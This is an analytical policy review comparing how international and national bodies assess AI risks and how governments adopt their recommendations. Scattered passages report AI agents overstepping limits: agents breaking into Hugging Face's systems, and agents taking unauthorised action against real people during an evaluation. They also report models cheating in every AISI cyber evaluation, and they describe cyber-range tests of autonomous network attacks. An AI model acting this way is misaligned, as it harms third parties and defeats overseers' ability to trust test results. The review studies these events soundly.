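The clearest sign of uptake is the European Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on reporting serious incidents, which was meant to be consistent with the OECD's framework. There is little sign of uptake elsewhere. California wrote its own definitions into SB 53, and Costa Rica was still asking for a common format at the UN Dialogue in July 2026. Governments approved the framework, but most seem to have done nothing more, so "accepted without action" is a fair grade for them.

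The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents relies on news coverage, so it misses incidents that companies keep out of the press. Many of these would probably come to light only if companies were legally required to report them.

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023. Its main result was a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly on their systems and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

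In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). It launched the questionnaire in February 2025. The first version had 39 questions about how a company tests for risks, secures its systems, handles incidents, assigns responsibility and labels AI-generated content, and about its safety research and its work for the wider public.

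The OECD had published 60 reports by 19 November 2026, 25 of them from 2025. They came from 44 organisations, including OpenAI, Microsoft and a preparatory school in South Korea. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had reported again, but Amazon and SoftBank had not. None of the reports came from Chinese companies or from Meta, which had helped to develop the questionnaire.

The OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" organisations' answers before publication, and that taking part doesn't certify that an organisation follows the code.

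The fullest independent study of the first round is by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. They read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. (Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, give money to the Brookings Institution, which published the study, and one of the authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business.)

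The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about models. Most reports didn't clearly separate current practices from plans and trials. The reports described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results. A third of them relied heavily on links to outside pages, which a company can edit without changing its report.

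Bogen and colleagues attribute some of this to the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?" A company can truthfully answer that it has a privacy policy without explaining how it keeps personal details out of its training data. A customer choosing between two suppliers would learn very little from such answers.

Scoring the reports would make them easier to compare, but companies dislike the idea. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, describe a meeting in Tokyo where they showed participants some evaluation criteria and a sample ranking. Some participants objected strongly, and the researchers concluded that simple rankings could discourage companies from reporting. They may be right, but a scheme that can't show which companies are behind loses most of its power to embarrass them.

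### The update of May 2026

The OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026. It is simpler, has separate questions for organisations that build models and those that only use them, and covers AI agents. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. This lets readers count how many organisations report a practice, but the ticked answers are no easier to verify than written ones.

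The OECD (2026) listed 55 organisations that had promised to report under the new version. By 19 November, about 20 of them had done so. The French developer Mistral was among those that had not, but the OECD accepts reports at any time, so the missing reports may just be late.

The answers about agents are the most useful so far. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, covers 31 reports filed between June and September. Twenty-six of the organisations build or use agents. Of those, 20 reported specific ways of identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. The UN Panel had called for this kind of assessment in July. If the self-reports are accurate, most of these organisations were not yet doing it, and the true number doing it is below eight if some overstated their practices.

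OpenAI had already submitted a report in response to the questionnaire when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The breach doesn't make the questionnaire worthless, since answering it could not have secured a network. But Bogen and colleagues had found that some leading developers were vague about how their policies work in practice, which is what a reader worried about a breach would have needed to know.

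The new version also overlaps with EU law. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, found that 80% of the questions concern matters covered by EU requirements. Of those questions, 58% matched the EU's rules strongly or in part, a little under half of the whole questionnaire. A company that complies with EU law can therefore reuse its paperwork. The public benefits because the company may previously have shown that material only to regulators, but filing the report need not change how the company behaves.

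The G7 leaders put no public pressure on companies to report when it would have been easiest to do so. Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders' texts from Évian in June 2026, less than three weeks after the update, did not mention the Hiroshima Process. The leaders adopted nine declarations and invited AI executives to a working lunch. The invited companies included Meta and Mistral, which had both helped to develop the questionnaire but had never filed a report. The leaders may have raised this in private, but they could easily have added a sentence to a declaration. Without one, companies could reasonably conclude that the leaders were not tracking who reported.

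### UNESCO and the case of Chile

UNESCO directs its monitoring at governments. Its 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It is soft law and covers far more than the Hiroshima code, with 11 policy areas that include education, health, the environment and gender. (*The Gender Code* (2025) points out that neither of the two main Hiroshima documents mentions gender.)

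The Recommendation rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, but a government can adopt it and still keep its surveillance systems. China adopted it along with the other member states, and its police use facial recognition widely.

UNESCO's readiness assessments are meant to make the Recommendation more concrete. Experts in a country work through a long list of questions about its laws, society, economy, education and technical infrastructure, and consult officials, companies and civil society. They then write an advisory report with recommendations to the government. UNESCO does not rank the countries, which probably makes governments more willing to admit weaknesses but also means that ministers face no domestic pressure from a poor ranking.

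Chile completed one of the first assessments, in 2023. In May 2024 the government published a revised national AI policy and sent Congress a bill that sorts uses of AI by risk, much as the EU's AI Act does. UNESCO presented both as following its recommendations. The lower house approved the bill in 2025 and passed it to the Senate. At that point, the recommendations had been "carried out in part". Officials had a new policy to follow, but the bill was not yet law, so it gave no new rights to people such as job applicants rejected by a biased hiring program.

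The assessment's own contribution is harder to establish. Chile already had a national AI policy from 2021, and members of its Congress had introduced an AI bill in April 2023. The EU had also provided a regulatory model that many countries were copying. UNESCO's assessment most likely gave a government that already wanted to act a list of things to do and some outside support, but an unwilling government could have accepted the same report and done nothing.

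The United States, where most leading AI developers are based, rejoined UNESCO in 2023 but has announced that it will leave again at the end of December 2026.

### Whether reporting changes conduct

The UN Panel found that few governance instruments come with evidence of results, and this is also true of the Hiroshima Process. The best evidence in its favour comes from 30- to 45-minute interviews that Ema and colleagues held with people from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. Many interviewees said that preparing the answers had made departments coordinate and think about who was responsible for what, which is a real but modest change. Others said they had mainly reorganised information that was already public. Most of the interviewees had drafted the reports themselves, so they had little reason to call the work pointless.

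Bogen and colleagues asked reporting organisations whether the process had encouraged changes to their internal policies. The published findings describe benefits such as spotting gaps and clarifying responsibilities, but don't include a count of the answers. The team recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack, so a count would have been weak evidence anyway.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and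 11 companies scored zero.

A zero meant that the researchers had not found sufficient public evidence. A company may have excellent security and good reasons not to disclose it, and some of the 16 companies barely develop models. The study also has no scores from before the commitments, so it can't show whether signing changed anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish what they did for each commitment within six months and say what they would have done without it.

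Scores based on company documents can also make a policy look like a practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Microsoft 75% for having a "strong speak-up culture", citing a passage in Microsoft's own framework that says employees can report concerns anonymously and without retaliation. The passage is evidence that a reporting channel exists, but a researcher would have to talk to employees to learn whether they dare to use it.

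Many large companies publish nothing about AI risks when they are not asked to report. Saeri and colleagues searched 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged no AI risks, and the estimate for the top 1,000 is 62%. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The researchers gathered most of the documents in early 2026, before that summer's breaches. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was listed. An Australian bank funded the study and reviewed its design.

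The strongest evidence that disclosure can change conduct comes from climate policy. Saeri and colleagues cite research on a British rule that made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions. Those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies. This is much better evidence than an interview or a score because the researchers had a comparison group and a measurable outcome.

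However, it supports mandatory reporting, and the Hiroshima scheme is voluntary. A researcher could compare developers that file reports with similar ones that don't on something outsiders can observe, such as how quickly each discloses a security breach. But careful companies may be more willing to report, so even a clear difference would not prove that filing made them more careful.

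## How the reviews differ in method and scope

The ten official reviews compared here differ in where their facts come from, who can change the text, and which subjects they leave out. Companies that report under the Hiroshima code decide what to tell the public. Most of the other reviews also rely on facts that someone else chose to measure or disclose, though some can check them. In this comparison, "approval" means that governments had to accept the text before publication, not just that they could comment on a draft.

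| Review | Who set it up or appointed it | What it leaves out | Evidence | Dissent | Government approval | Frequency | May recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report | Britain, with writers the chair recruits | Since 2026: bias, privacy, copyright, environment | Published research, expert and company comments | Describes rival views without counting them | No | Yearly | No |
| The Panel | UN General Assembly | Military AI | Published research, company disclosures | "Broad consensus", no dissenting notes | No | Yearly, plus briefs | No |
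| Advisory Body | UN Secretary-General | No firm exclusion | Consultations, written submissions | Majority consensus | No | Interim and final report | Yes |
| EU expert group | European Commission | Long-term risks, except in a footnote | Members' expertise | Negotiated out of the text | No | Two reports in 2019 | Yes |
| Council of Europe committee | Member governments | National defence | Legal analysis | Left some options open | Yes | Once | Yes |
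| California report | The governor | A position on any bill | Research, lessons from other industries | None printed | No | Once | Yes |
| Commons science committee | MPs | Whatever its terms of reference omit | Written evidence, public hearings | Recorded votes | No, but ministers reply | Interim and final report | Yes |
| GAO audits | Congress | Mostly, what Congress does not ask about | Agency records and interviews | Prints agencies' objections | No, but agencies comment | Repeated | Yes |
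| FSB reports | National financial authorities | Harm outside the financial system | Surveys of those authorities | Consensus | Yes, in effect | Every year or so | Yes |
| Hiroshima reports | The G7, through the OECD | Organisations that do not volunteer | Companies' unchecked answers | Does not arise | No | At any time | No |

The most important difference between the reviews is where their evidence comes from. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) distinguishes producing evidence from synthesising it and from forming a consensus about it. GAO comes closest to producing evidence, because it checks agencies' records itself. The Safety Report and the Panel mostly synthesise existing evidence. If a developer doesn't publish a test result, neither their reports nor any committee that relies on them will have it.

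The reviews differ in how much they reveal about dissent. A Commons committee's minutes show who objected to a paragraph, but readers of the Panel's report can't tell whether anyone did.

Few of the ten reviews needed governments to approve the text. The best-known scientific assessments on other subjects do need it.

### The climate and biodiversity panels

The UN set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. All its member states sit in a plenary, which decides the rules and the outline of each report. The scientists then work through several stages:

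1. Governments and organisations nominate experts, using standard forms that list their field and publications.
2. A bureau of experts picks the authors, balancing expertise, region, gender and discipline.
3. The authors join one of three working groups, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, or on limiting climate change.
4. Outside experts comment on a first draft, and experts and governments comment on a second. The 2021 volume on physical science drew more than 78,000 comments.
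5. Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus, with authors in the room. They accept the much longer chapters as a whole.

Governments can weaken or delete a sentence in the summary, but they should not be able to insert a false one, because the authors can refuse changes that contradict the chapters.

According to Bommasani, the authors aim for reasoned agreement rather than settling disagreements by vote. Where they can't agree, they use fixed terms tied to probabilities ("very likely" means at least 90%) or set out the competing interpretations.

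The Council on Foreign Relations says a cycle lasts six to seven years. Bommasani writes that a report comes out every five years, but he counts six reports in 37 years, which averages just over six years per report.

The biodiversity panel, IPBES, has a structure similar to the IPCC's. Its plenary of states sets the rules and approves the summaries, while experts assess the evidence and write the chapters. Its assessments take about three years, so government approval does not by itself require a cycle as long as the IPCC's.

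### Whether AI reviews should copy them

The best argument for copying the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is that government approval gives a report authority. A government that has approved a statement finds it awkward to deny it at the next negotiation, and Bommasani notes that IPCC reports were closely tied to the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The United States never backed the 2026 Safety Report, so American officials can dispute it without contradicting an earlier approval. Even so, approval did not keep the United States in the Paris Agreement, though its delegates had approved climate summaries for decades.

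The long review also catches mistakes. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the UN Panel's thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and even the first annual report took only months to produce.

The main objection is that such assessments take too long. A six-year cycle that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would end in late 2028. Even three years, the length of a biodiversity assessment, is long. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the tasks would become about 200 times longer in three years. The trend may not last, but a three-year-old account of AI agents would be of little use even if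 progress were much slower.

The other objection is political pressure. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that approving IPCC summaries has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The problem could be worse for AI, because most frontier developers are in two countries and a consensus rule would give both governments a veto. The United States voted against appointing the Panel's members, so under that rule it might well have blocked the Panel's first report.

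The objections to copying the whole procedure are stronger, but they apply mainly to the plenary and the long cycle. An AI panel would not need any government's permission to adopt probability terms or to publish dissenting views and reviewers' comments with its replies. These steps would add weeks rather than years. Line-by-line approval might still be worth the wait for texts that go out of date slowly, such as a shared definition of an AI incident.

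Before the UN set up its Panel, Bommasani proposed using NeurIPS, an AI conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, to form a consensus. A conference would involve far more scientists than a panel of 40, but NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding, as he acknowledges, and no government has agreed to listen to it.

### Testing by a government institute

AISI produces its own evidence by testing models, aiming to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. AISI says its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, in fields including cyber, chemistry and biology.

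To test cyber skills, the institute builds ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences. An attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI, in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

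The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber agency, reviewed the design. Zero Energy has stronger controls than earlier ranges and, unlike them, no weak path planted for models to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

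| OpenAI model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Constantin also reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before.

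Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence about this network. If the runs were independent, a model that succeeded less than 78% of the time would have had at most about a 5% chance of such a streak. But all twelve runs were on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence about other companies' networks.

The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error can't explain why Sol failed and its successors succeeded, though it may have made their success easier.

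Direct testing has weaknesses that a literature review doesn't. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber evaluations, so testers have to examine how a model reached its score. AISI also found that models do better with more computing power, so failing a test with little computing power is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill. Tests can also do harm. In one routine evaluation, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

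Even a perfect test would not give a government the probability of a serious attack. In nuclear safety, engineers list the ways a reactor can fail, estimate the probability of each step and combine them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works poorly for general-purpose AI because nobody can list its failures in advance. For Zero Energy, a regulator would also need to know three things the institute did not measure: how many attackers could get such a model without safeguards, how many real networks resemble the simulated one, and how often defenders would stop the attack.

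### China's risk classification

TC260, a state standards committee, published the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second a year later. The committee classifies risks rather than testing models or assessing studies. The first version separates risks inherent in the technology, such as poisoned training data, from risks in its use, such as fraud. It matches these risks with technical countermeasures and gives guidance to developers, service providers and users.

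The second version adds principles for grading a system's risk by its setting, its capability and the scale of its use. An AI agent that drafts letters for one company would rank low on setting and scale. If a power company let the same agent control a regional grid, the setting alone would raise its grade. The EU's AI Act also sorts many systems by their use.

The framework is soft law and recommends measures freely. It carries more weight than most voluntary texts because the committee that wrote it also writes the technical standards Chinese AI services use to show regulators they comply with binding rules. Its scope is also wider than outsiders might expect, since the first version already listed the danger that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people.

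The framework is weak on evidence. Companies can use a classification to identify which dangers to consider, but it gives little indication of how likely each one is. The framework contains no dissenting notes, so readers can't see whether any of the experts involved thought a risk was exaggerated.

### Can AI agents carry out a serious cyberattack unaided?

The methods are easiest to compare on a single question. The table also includes the NCSC, whose assessments combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and open sources, according to its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*.

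| Review | Date | Answer | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's framework | September 2024 | AI could automate attacks and lower the skill they need | Names the danger, gives no likelihood |
| Safety Report | February 2026 | Nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack | Firm about published reports, which leave out secret attacks |
| AISI | April 2026 | Sometimes, on a weakly defended simulated network | Three of ten attempts |
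| The Panel's report | July 2026 | Models find and exploit flaws faster than human teams, but no verdict on a whole attack | Individual cases, many from developers |
| The Panel's brief | September 2026 | Agents had broken into parts of two companies' systems with nobody directing each step | Firm about the event, based largely on the companies' accounts |
| NCSC | November 2026 | Attacks assisted by AI had risen markedly, all through familiar weaknesses | Reports from affected organisations |
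| AISI | December 2026 | Yes, on a hardened simulated network | Every completed run by two models, without safeguards or defenders |

The answers changed from "nobody has reported one" to "yes, in a simulation" in ten months. They do not contradict one another, because the Safety Report covered publicly known attacks, AISI measured ability, and the Panel's brief examined one event.

The July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows the limits of synthesis. One of its cases is a 27-year-old flaw that a model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. The discovery was impressive, but finding a flaw is only one step of an attack. In April, AISI had already published a test that covered all the steps.

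The NCSC adds evidence about real attackers, which a simulation can't provide. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared by 22 September. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 November the NCSC's chief executive was still warning of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months.

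Three weeks later the agency said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the rise largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The attackers didn't need a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra. Some may have used AI for attacks they would have made anyway, so the total number of attacks may not have risen as much.

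The other kinds of review can't settle the question, but they can examine its practical implications. A parliamentary committee can ask a minister whether the state could stop a dangerous model. An auditor can check whether an agency has fixed the flaws that an AI agent would exploit. The Bank of England can examine what would happen to payments if an attack succeeded. The Hiroshima questionnaire can show whether a developer says it tests for the danger.

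### What speed costs

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published its review 18 days later, on 1 December. OpenAI released the model after the testing but before AISI published. The Panel's brief came out about two months after the Hugging Face breach, and the Safety Report came out about two months after its cut-off for evidence.

The quickest review received the least outside checking. The NCSC reviewed the design of Zero Energy, but 18 days was too short for the several rounds of outside review that the IPCC requires. With more time, AISI might have corrected the setup error and run the test again.

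Estimates that are published quickly can also change quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. At the first rate, task length would grow almost threefold in a year, and at the second, almost sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the newer trend. Officials who used the November figure would have planned for much slower progress than occurred, while those who waited for a settled figure would have had none all year.

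For cyber risk, publishing quickly is worth the errors, because AISI can issue a correction within weeks and a company can repair its network without waiting for certainty. A legislature writing a capability threshold into a statute has more reason to wait until another laboratory has repeated the test.

### The effect of excluding military AI

The mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also limits what it can say about cyberattacks. The Panel may describe a criminal's use of an AI agent to break into a hospital, but not an army's use of the same agent against a power station. The same limit applies to biology. The Panel lists the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-state actors as a gap in the evidence, so its scope includes a terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen, but not a military laboratory that asks the same question.

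The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention leave out defence too. A government comparing the three texts for gaps could easily miss this one because they all share it. National bodies such as the NSCAI and the NCSC do cover military or state threats, but they rely partly on secret evidence that other countries can't check.

The exclusion probably made the Panel possible. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but states with large armed forces would have had a strong reason to oppose one that let outside scientists examine their weapons.

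Governments discuss autonomous weapons separately, at a UN arms conference in Geneva. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, they agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

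The Geneva talks fill only part of the gap. They concern weapons that can select and attack a target without human intervention, so they probably don't cover an army's hacking agents or software that only recommends targets to a commander. The negotiators can invite scientists to advise them, but they can't ask the Panel how reliably people can control an AI agent in a weapon, even though the Panel has studied that problem in civilian systems.

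## Why some recommendations are adopted and others are not

Governments fully carried out only four of the 42 recommendations counted below. They set up the UN Panel, subsidised American chip factories, made sexual deepfakes a crime in Britain and halted planned AI guardrails in Australia. These measures have little in common, so they were probably not all adopted for the same reason.

### Uptake by type of recommendation

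| What the recommendation asks for | Carried out | In part | Accepted without action | Rejected | Unanswered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a body or forum | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Publish information or guidance | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Require or support tests | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| License, prohibit or otherwise bind by law | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| Spend money | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
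| Loosen rules | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 4 | 17 | 15 | 4 | 2 | 42 |

The recommendations come from 14 reviews. A package with a single grade, such as the Council of Europe's ideas for a treaty, counts once.

Governments acted at least in part on about half of the recommendations in every row with more than one entry, so the type of measure alone barely predicts whether a recommendation is adopted. The row on binding law also makes adoption look stronger than it is, because its seven successes include two measures against sexual deepfakes, a commitment on nuclear weapons and a treaty that is not yet in force, and none of the seven requires a licence to train or release a frontier model.

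The Australian Productivity Commission's advice to pause the guardrails is the only recommendation in the category of loosening rules. The category excludes Draghi's call for a pause because he made it in a speech. One case is too few to calculate an adoption rate.

The sample is small and far from random. It includes four of the House task force's 89 recommendations and eight of the science committee's 62, mostly prominent requests that were easy to check. It leaves out the 19 NSCAI recommendations in the 2021 defence act, which would raise the success rate, and GAO's audit of civilian agencies, which would lower it. Most of the agencies that GAO asked to correct their lists of AI systems had not done so by July 2025, so even requests to publish information often fail.

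The success rate depends more on the definition of success than on how each recommendation is sorted. The *Future of Defense Taskforce Implementation Report* (2023) graded the 55 recommendations of the Future of Defense Task Force, an American body that also wrote the report. It counted 14 as fully or nearly fully implemented, 34 as partly implemented or started, and seven as stalled. The success rate is therefore 25% if only the first group counts, or 87% if the second group counts too. For the 42 recommendations examined in this section, the equivalent rates are 10% and 50%.

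### Three uses of expert advice

Grades of uptake show what governments did, but advice can also matter in ways they don't capture. The American social scientist Carol Weiss distinguished three uses of research. Officials may act on it directly, it may slowly change how they think about a problem, or they may use it to justify a decision they have already made. Daviter (2015), in *The political use of knowledge in the policy process*, reports that Weiss called the slow change "knowledge creep" and thought it could take ten years or more, which is much longer than most of the AI reviews have existed.

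Weiss thought direct use of research was rare. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of her 1979 article, lists the conditions she thought it needed, including a well-defined decision, officials with the authority to make it, clear findings that arrive while they are deciding, and no strong opposing political interests. She expected direct effects mostly on narrow, low-level decisions. The British deepfake offence fits that description, but the UN Panel doesn't, because creating it took five months of bargaining among governments.

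In California, the Safety Report shaped how legislators explained the difficulty of regulating AI. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, quoted the report's account of the evidence dilemma at length and used its categories of risk. This is better evidence of the report's influence than the second-hand claim about California's incident rules. But the committee credited its amendments to the governor's working group.

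Draghi's call for a pause seems to have helped justify the EU's delay of its high-risk rules more than it caused the delay. Companies had asked for a pause before he did, so his speech gave the Commission a respected supporter for a step it was already under pressure to take.

Daviter argues that scholars define the political use of expertise too narrowly when they reduce it to justification, because organisations also use expertise to claim control of an issue. Executive Order 14409, issued long after he wrote, illustrates his point. It treats frontier models as a hacking risk, which makes them a matter for the National Security Agency. If it had defined them by their ability to help someone make a pathogen, health officials would have had a stronger claim to control the issue.

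Governments may also appoint experts to deflect blame. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, a study of Chile from 1990 to 2022, argues that governments avoid appointing commissions when handing authority to experts carries more risk than benefit. California Governor Gavin Newsom took some of that risk when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and appointed a working group. One of the group's leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had opposed the bill, but Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that the group's recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had vetoed.

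### Credible, relevant and legitimate advice

David Cash and his colleagues studied why decision-makers use some scientific advice and ignore the rest. Their paper *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) argues that advice is more likely to work when it is credible, relevant and legitimate. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), by Cash, Clark and colleagues, defines advice as credible if it meets scientific standards, relevant if it bears on a choice the reader faces, and legitimate if it comes from a process that the people affected consider fair.

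Advice with a serious weakness in salience, credibility or legitimacy can fail even if it has the other two. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the parties to the biodiversity treaty largely ignored because it addressed questions that didn't matter to them. The Gladstone plan had a similar problem because it called for licensing AI developers, which the State Department had no power to do.

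Advisers often have to trade one quality against another. For example, if officials help set the questions, the answers become more relevant, but critics may suspect political interference. Governments argued about this trade-off when discussing the UN Panel's links to member states.

The theory is better at explaining why governments ignore a whole report than why they adopt one recommendation but not another. The Advisory Body's seven recommendations came from the same authors and process, so they should have been about equally credible and legitimate. Yet governments created the Panel and postponed the fund. Saying that the fund was less relevant to them only restates this result unless someone measures relevance before the decision.

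### Seven explanations and their exceptions

Comparing two recommendations from the same review is a fairer test of why some recommendations are adopted and others are not, because the quality of the review is the same for both. This table uses such pairs where the record includes them.

| Explanation | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made legal text | Congress put 25 of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's 52 legislative recommendations into one defence act | It left out the other 27, although the commission's staff had drafted 54 proposals |
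| An addressee with power to act | The State Department could not grant the licences in the Gladstone plan | Congress could have enacted most of its own task force's advice and enacted almost none |
| Low cost | Governments created the UN Panel without new money and postponed the global fund | British ministers refused to name developers that denied access to models, which would have cost almost nothing |
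| A deadline or open legislative slot | The NSCAI used the yearly defence act | The EU postponed its high-risk rules six days before they were due to begin |
| A change of government | Trump revoked the order behind requirements that GAO had found fully implemented | Britain's deepfake offence survived the change from Conservatives to Labour |
| Industry opposition | California removed outside audits from SB 53 | Bans that industry had kept out of the EU's ethics guidelines returned in the AI Act |
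| Rivalry between the United States and China | Congress subsidised chip factories | The NSCAI's technology council, also meant to help the country compete, was never created |

Recommendations do best when they come with draft law and there is an opportunity to pass it. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Legislative Proposals* (2022) contains 54 legislative drafts. The NSCAI also included draft law with its earlier advice, in an appendix to its *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations*, which helps explain how Congress could enact some of that advice before the final report. After the final report came out, the commission's director, Yll Bajraktari, told Defense Daily that he had about six months to promote the "low-hanging fruit", as distinct from the "big moves", for which he looked to the White House and Congress.

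Recommendations on some subjects are also easier to include in a defence act than others. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the defence act for 2026, many meant to speed up its adoption. A rule on how the Pentagon tests AI fits naturally into such an act, whereas a licensing system for commercial developers would meet more resistance.

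The Solarium commission also benefited from having four sitting members of Congress, some of whom sponsored its proposals, according to FDD's *Congress Poised To Enact Unprecedented Cyber Defense Legislation* (2020). But all 24 members of the House AI task force were sitting legislators, and that did little to get its recommendations adopted. In *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, Tama (2011) argues that serving politicians can even be a handicap, because they face the same partisan pressures on a commission as in Congress.

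There is direct evidence that industry opposition weakened California's SB 53. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published a second analysis of the bill, which lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators had dropped the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and narrowed the incident rules. Under the July wording, a loss of control counted as an incident if it damaged someone's property or finances, and a model's deception of its developer counted without proof that it increased catastrophic risk. That wording would have made it harder for OpenAI to argue that the Hugging Face breach was exempt.

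Anthropic supported the bill, however, and the duty to publish a safety framework survived. Companies more readily accepted describing their own precautions than having outsiders check them.

In most of the pairs, recommendations did better when they gave no outsider new power over a company or a government's budget. The UN Panel can't bind anyone, the deepfake offence mainly affects individual offenders, and chip subsidies pay companies. Audits, the global fund and mandatory guardrails each faced an organised opponent or a funder reluctant to pay. The technology council is an exception because it threatened no company and still failed. The AI Act is another, although legislators postponed its costliest duties before they took effect. This pattern comes from a few dozen past cases and could easily fail to hold in the next one.

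Tama would give more weight to crises. He studied more than 50 American national security commissions and found that reform happened only when political conditions favoured it, usually after a disaster. In January 2001 a commission warned of a direct attack on Americans at home, and the new administration largely ignored it. After the attacks of 11 September, Senator Joseph Lieberman based a bill on the commission's main proposal, and the Department of Homeland Security was created in November 2002.

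The breaches of summer 2026 may help get recommendations from older AI reports adopted, but so far they have led only to bills in Congress, not laws. A crisis isn't essential, since SB 53 passed without any comparable disaster. Tama (2012), in *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, also expects commissions to achieve more when the executive branch sets them up, but the NSCAI and the Solarium commission did well even though Congress created them.

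### Influence or coincidence in SB 53

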